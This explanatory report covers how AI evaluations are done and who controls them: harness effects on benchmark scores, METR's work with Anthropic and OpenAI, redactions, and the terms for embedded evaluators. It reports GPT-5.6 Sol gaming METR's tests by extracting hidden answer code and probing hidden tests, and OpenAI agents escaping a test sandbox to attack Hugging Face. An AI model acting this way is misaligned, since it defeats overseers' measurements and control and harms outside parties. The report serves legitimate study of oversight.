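The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays through a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. The 99.9% measures Astra with memory features that OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what OpenAI's customers would use. Only the 62.7% can be compared with other companies' scores, and only with those on the Standard harness. Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site did too. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

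The third row of scores would look less impressive if other companies' models had equally helpful software. Strands Agents, which makes a harness (software for running AI agents), says Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is even roughly right, most of the gap between Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's official 30.16% comes from the difference in harnesses.

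The Standard harness can also disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so discarding that reasoning may hurt them more than it hurts models trained differently. PC Magazine's 1999 server test had a similar problem, because leaving both systems untuned favoured Linux. For a company choosing a product, the fairest comparison might let every developer supply its own adapter under common rules. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels each one.

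### Settings missing from most reports

Readers can see the harness effect on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize ran the same model both ways and published the results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that such detail is rare. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same kind of result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none.

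The researchers used existing public databases, so a setting missing from their records may appear in a document that nobody had entered. Their other main finding depends less on such details. For 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to check it against. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

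### Three answers from one test

Even a tester that publishes its settings has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, had to make this decision in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

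The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests METR would use to score its work. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
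|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Each rule has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the horizon. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The amount of cheating may also depend on METR's prompts and the wording of the tasks.

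METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. If it had followed its usual rule and published only the 11.3 hours, readers would have seen a precise-looking number without knowing that a different scoring decision would have multiplied it by more than 20. Instead of relying on these estimates, METR used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

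## METR's safety assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tasks before it turned to scores that OpenAI had supplied, but no outside test can measure how fast a company is developing unreleased models or how well it controls them. To measure these, an evaluator needs access to the company's records and staff, and the company decides what the evaluator may see and publish. METR worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under these conditions in 2026. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

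### What METR accepts from the companies

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing tests of AI systems, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR is funded by donations and does not charge for assessing AI companies' risks, but it does accept some free use of their models. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models), both of which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In an older statement, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had received computing credits from the companies but did not yet have formal agreements committing them to give it access.

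The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. For example, METR could accept money from a donor who held Anthropic shares without breaking its rule, but that donor might care what METR wrote about Anthropic.

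METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the process. METR has no fee to lose, but it can't study a company from the inside if the company withdraws access.

### A pilot at four companies and two short investigations

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read unpublished evidence. The report assessed the risk that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. Each company got a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR disclosed in the public one. In posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that the companies had "no editorial control". METR showed them a draft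 a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made small edits after their comments.

One term that favored the companies was a "silent exit option", which apparently let a company drop out without METR announcing it. A company that expected a bad report could have left, much as a security vendor can keep a disappointing single-product test private. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others dropped out. METR also decided which removals were important enough to mention, and it concedes that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

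Around the same time, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how well the company monitors its AI agents, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The researcher found weaknesses, but METR's staff judged in their *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that these would be very hard for current models to exploit.

The other short engagement came after OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that hundreds of agents eventually joined in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR published the investigation, which it called "brief", on 26 August and lists it with the risk assessments for which it accepts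 no compensation.

METR has criticised a company it depended on. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much more material to review.

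### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. The findings are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A German translation of the report's opening, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also lists Anthropic's analyses of the acceleration of AI development and its forecasts for future models. The unreleased models included three code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had ended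 between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It called the estimate very uncertain and put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the team did not entirely agree, but most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely.

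The most concrete support for the estimate is a calculation from benchmark scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before.

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic's models had gained about as much in one year as in the previous two.

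METR gave reasons this could be too high. The tests consist of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on less tidy work may be slower. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. In a hypothetical example, an index that rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards would give a ratio of 1.9, but only about 1.6 if a normal year would have brought 12 points. Doubts like these are presumably why METR's overall range is wider than the interval from the index alone.

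Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's own estimate is 0.2 higher, which it attributes to the newer, unreleased models in its data. Those models add little to the estimate but may change how one interprets it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could explain the record by a single jump, with Anthropic's model Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress. One jump raises the average for the year but gives no reason to expect the next year to be as fast. The newer models' scores make that explanation hard to defend, but outsiders cannot test those models.

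### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for Anthropic's training. It was much less sure of its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled, AI supplied 80% of that increase, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

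Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because a gain for one person doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. Suppose that half of a 100-day project goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, the project still takes 54 days, which is less than twice as fast. METR had objected to Anthropic's survey in May for similar reasons, so it was equally strict whether the results supported a reassuring conclusion or pointed towards faster progress.

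| Estimate | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | Rise in Anthropic's index, without the newest internal models |
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Rise in the same index, with them |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR | Overall judgement from all the evidence |
| About 12 times | Anthropic's staff | Their own productivity |

Most of Anthropic's researchers used AI as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no convincing evidence that a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, would slow Anthropic down within 12 months. But its view of this had changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

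### The redactions

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information from the public version. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The public report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

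NDTV adds that the redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz regrets the redaction of the bottleneck analysis, which bears directly on how fast AI will progress next year. Without it, readers have just the conclusion, which METR itself only partly trusts.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would for clear evidence, which a competent evaluator can summarize with little loss. Conclusions from ambiguous evidence depend on how the evaluator weighs each part, and other researchers would have wanted to try different weights. The 288 versions of one survival-prediction study showed that such choices can change the answer.

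Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day of publication. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic had decided it would be wrong to reveal exactly what drove the speed-up, because the information was "commercially sensitive" and could show other developers how to go faster. He argued that this would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

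The safety argument is reasonable, because publishing a technique that doubles the speed of AI research would probably speed up Anthropic's rivals. But the commercial argument justifies removing the same material, so an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic removed for each reason. Neither argument rules out showing the full 100 pages in confidence to a second evaluator or a government agency, which could then say whether it agreed with METR. The Food and Drug Administration does something like this when its statisticians reanalyse a drug company's unpublished data.

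### How unwelcome the findings were

A result that goes against its sponsor normally deserves nearly full weight. Anthropic hosted this assessment but did not pay for it, and METR's main finding was awkward for the company. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to improve its models more slowly.

Other people at Anthropic may have welcomed the finding. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever, and some investors would like to hear that its products were improving twice as fast. The finding also supported Amodei's argument that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Readers therefore have little reason to trust the headline more on the grounds that it was unwelcome.

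METR's second report of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more critical of Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

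*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public wording with the private version that METR had read. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

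The public sentence was true by Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out that Anthropic considered the opposite plausible. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission. This finding is the most believable part of METR's work, because Anthropic gained nothing from it and METR could support it with Anthropic's own words. Anthropic could have removed the private wording too, but did not. That counts in the company's favour, although outsiders don't know what other embarrassing passages the full report contained.

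Some people drew stronger conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described the assessment as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under that policy.

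Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that METR was surprised. He says its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Mowshowitz is right about the team, the result is somewhat more credible, because people who find the opposite of what they expected are less likely to have read their own views into ambiguous data.

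### What an outsider can still check

| METR's finding | Possible outside check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled | Partly, from released models, and more fully if Anthropic releases the newer ones |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Hardly, without Anthropic's internal figures |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | No direct check |
| No clear bottleneck within 12 months | Not now, but later progress will be informative |
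| The public risk report understated the acceleration | Yes, from the passages METR quoted |

If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, other testers can run the benchmarks and check the scores. Nobody can test the 80% share this way, because that would require rerunning Anthropic's year without AI to see how far it would have got. Even with full publication, that figure would have been a matter of judgement, but other people could have judged it too.

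All of METR's findings also depend on Anthropic having supplied complete and accurate data. The certifier TÜV Rheinland read PIP's documents for years without discovering that its breast implants contained the wrong gel. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report that year. METR conceded at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic misled METR in 2026, and a company that wanted to look cautious would be unlikely to invent data showing that it had doubled its speed.

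Redaction makes the chance that METR's conclusion is wrong harder to estimate, though not higher. How much the report should change a reader's mind depends on how often METR would find a doubling that had not happened, which the full evidence would help the reader judge. Without that evidence, the reader has to rely on METR's record, which includes the critical review in May and three openly conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

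### The October terms for six METR staff

McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from the embedded evaluator scheme, which gives outsiders nearly the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee has. The assessment began well before Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September. It was still under way on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

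The day before, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The November report cites this proposal as the basis for METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

The terms for the embedded team differ from those of the November assessment in several ways.

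| | November assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general |
| Access | Internal data, a private risk report and interviews | Internal tools and systems, much as employees have |
| What Anthropic may remove | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| What METR may say about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | It may also publicly call them excessive, without revealing the content |

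Anthropic says it cannot veto the embedded team's findings. It keeps customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work for other firms, but generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. In September, when the two sides were still negotiating, Anthropic expected METR to fund its own participation.

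These terms are better for readers than those of the November assessment, but how much better depends on the categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. If the categories cover little else, most of the evidence that Anthropic removed in November might have stayed in the report under the new terms. But Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and METR relied on that kind of data in November. If the categories include such data, a future report on acceleration could have nearly as many gaps, although METR could complain about them more openly.

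Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objected to the team's size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Krell also thought it was better than having no one there, but wanted the team to grow as the models become more capable.

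The six team members work under binding agreements and apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets and may keep the team from being influenced by METR's other dealings with the company. It also prevents the colleagues best placed to find a mistake in the team's analysis from reading it.

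## Who pays and appoints the evaluators of AI systems

Anthropic expected METR to pay for its own work inside the company, but Anthropic would pay for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised such evaluators. The two companies had announced a joint business group nine months earlier.

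### The agreement with Accenture

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's embedded evaluation work with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will evaluate models, deliberately try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, but these forecasts are not the price of the evaluation.

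Anthropic argued that Accenture knows how large organisations use AI. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic decided to pay Accenture directly because of the work's "importance and urgency", but thought the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Accenture will do similar work for other developers and that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators within weeks.

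A developer that waited for a public fund before giving any evaluator access might wait for years, so Anthropic had a fair reason to pay the first evaluator itself. The need to start soon is a weaker reason for choosing a business partner as that evaluator.

### The business the two companies already shared

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a part of Accenture built around Anthropic's Claude models, with its own teams and sales plans. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of the firm's programmers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in what Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment so far. The two companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and government agencies, and a centre, funded by both, to design more of them.

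Accenture uses Anthropic's models, sells services based on them and evaluates their safety. If Faculty reported that a Claude model was unsafe, Accenture's own customers might hesitate to buy those services, even if Anthropic took the criticism well.

An evaluator's other business that depends on a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. In an invented example, an evaluator earns $10 million a year from a developer for evaluations and another $90 million from selling services that depend on the developer's models. If a harsh report has a one-in-ten chance of ending the whole relationship, publishing it costs the evaluator $10 million on average. A firm that earned only the evaluation fee would lose $1 million on average. If a pooled fund paid for the evaluation instead, the first evaluator's average loss would fall only to $9 million, because the $90 million would still be at risk.

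Accenture's size also has advantages, since it can survive the loss of one client and could supply far more people than METR's team of six. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. But Accenture still isn't neutral about AI in general, since it now earns money when businesses trust either company's models enough to install them.

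On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Under the conditions quoted in The Straits Times, AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business with them", and no payment should depend on its findings.

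Accenture fails the condition on other business under any ordinary reading of "significant". It seems to meet the condition on ownership, and nothing suggests that its fee depends on what Faculty finds. The quoted conditions do not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, so under them Anthropic could have paid the same fee to a firm with no other interest in Claude.

### The October talks about publication

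In September Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication in their talks with evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

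Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that in its current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, the evaluators controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

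A new evaluator may well misunderstand a developer's systems and publish a mistake. Giving the developer a right to comment is enough to handle such mistakes, because the evaluator can correct the error or print the developer's objection beside it. A right to approve would also let the developer block a correct report, much as a DeWitt clause lets a database maker block an unfavourable benchmark.

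OpenAI's position leaves more to the evaluator, but how much depends on what counts as confidential. Some evaluators already work under contracts that can bar them from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent, and Reuters saw one such contract. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential at first. If a contract treats a failed safety test as confidential, the company can use its right to redact to remove the finding as well as the evidence.

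Both companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. Technology companies routinely guard against this in their contracts, and a person who has worked inside an AI developer may remember a valuable training method without copying any files. But the same facts can matter to a safety assessment, and someone with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Both companies were approaching possible share sales at very high valuations, so they also had commercial reasons to keep bad news private.

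The negotiators discussed two protections that would not change the text of a report. Company employees could watch the embedded team at work, or the company could prohibit evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. Staff might be less candid in interviews if they were being watched. Exclusivity would protect secrets better, but it would spread scarce experts more thinly and leave an evaluator with no other developer for comparison. Accenture could perhaps comply by sending different people to each client, but a small organisation would find that harder.

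### What dependence did to an unpaid report

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some direct evidence for this, although METR took no payment for the work.

OpenAI first planned for the researchers to spend two days on site, but they eventually spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

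OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

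That concern was partly public-spirited, because a report that frightened every developer would end such investigations. It may still have pushed the wording in the company's favour, and changing who paid would not have removed it. The two groups deserve credit for disclosing it, since readers could not otherwise have known about it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Both linked their dismissals to outside evaluators.

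KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's and Korbak's accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a longer post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

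Wang wrote that OpenAI said it had fired her for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Wall Street Journal sources quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

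Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR could still give it something he was not allowed to share, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against a critic. No public evidence shows which happened. The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak feared that the company would use the firings as a reason to work less with METR. That fear looked less justified in November, when OpenAI announced new work with METR.

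The dispute matters for evaluators even if OpenAI's account is right. Evaluators need employees to tell them which records to ask for, and employees who don't know what they may say will say less. Reuters reports that the open letter's conditions include protection from retaliation. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the staff and the company's secrets, and would make a later accusation easier to judge.

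### OpenAI's November agreements

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced a first round of embedded assessments by four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of each job at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
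| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; no fee |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and a planned test of monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

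Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the arrangement in unusual detail. OpenAI pays nothing to Transluce or its staff, but covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. It approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's refusals and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

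Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In a dispute, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full findings.

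The ban on publishing results about internal models removes much of what embedding is supposed to add. If Transluce found that a released model deceived its users in 2% of tests and an internal model did so in 20%, the public report could give only the 2%. The committee would see both figures and could act on them, but a reader would have to trust the committee. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, some of the most useful evidence came from unreleased models.

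Apollo's terms focus more on what employees may say. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo must find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing office rumours, and when a refusal is reported, readers can at least see where the evidence is weak.

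OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule is harder to defend after the dismissals, and it will discourage the employees who most want to speak privately.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company had set different terms for each assessor and kept the final say on much of what they would examine. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

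OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions it worked under an essential part of the agreement.

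The critics are right that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". But because the assessors are open about their terms, the agreements are easier to judge than the one Epoch AI signed for FrontierMath, under which it needed permission to name OpenAI as its funder.

Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's job looks more like consulting, because OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm that its client might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that client, whether or not it charges a fee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

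### What each remedy would change

The proposed remedies differ in which part of the arrangement they take from the developer. The table gives each in its simplest form.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure standard (AEF-1) | Usually the developer | Unchanged | Usually the developer | The contract decides, and readers learn the terms |
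| OpenAI's principles | The developer | Not fixed | The developer | The evaluator, after redactions |
| Philanthropic money | Developer and evaluator agree | Donors | The developer, by ending access, or the donors | The contract decides |
| Pooled industry fund | The developer, unless the fund assigns evaluators | Developers together | The fund, or the developer by ending access | The fund could set one rule for all |
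| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers | The government, and the developer if testing is voluntary | The government |
| Licensed private bodies | Usually the developer, from a list | Usually the developer | The developer, or the licensing authority | The licence could set the rule |

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independence, access and disclosure. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, but this doesn't change who chose Transluce or what OpenAI may redact. With the standard, readers can compare evaluators' terms, and a developer that refuses ordinary conditions has to refuse them publicly. It is also the cheapest remedy because it needs no new fund or agency.

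Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published its own proposal in September, with four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for assessing them. According to Reuters, the company and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing. The assessor should disclose its methods and conflicts of interest and control its findings, while the company protects sensitive information. Agreeing on scope in advance works like preregistration if the evaluator can still investigate unexpected results. Otherwise, the developer can keep awkward subjects out of the test from the start.

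The principles also allow the developer time to fix problems before publication. If an evaluator discovers how to make a model help with computer attacks, publishing immediately would help attackers. A finding that staff ignored a warning doesn't need this delay. A fixed deadline would keep a developer from using the delay to hold back findings until after a product launch or share sale.

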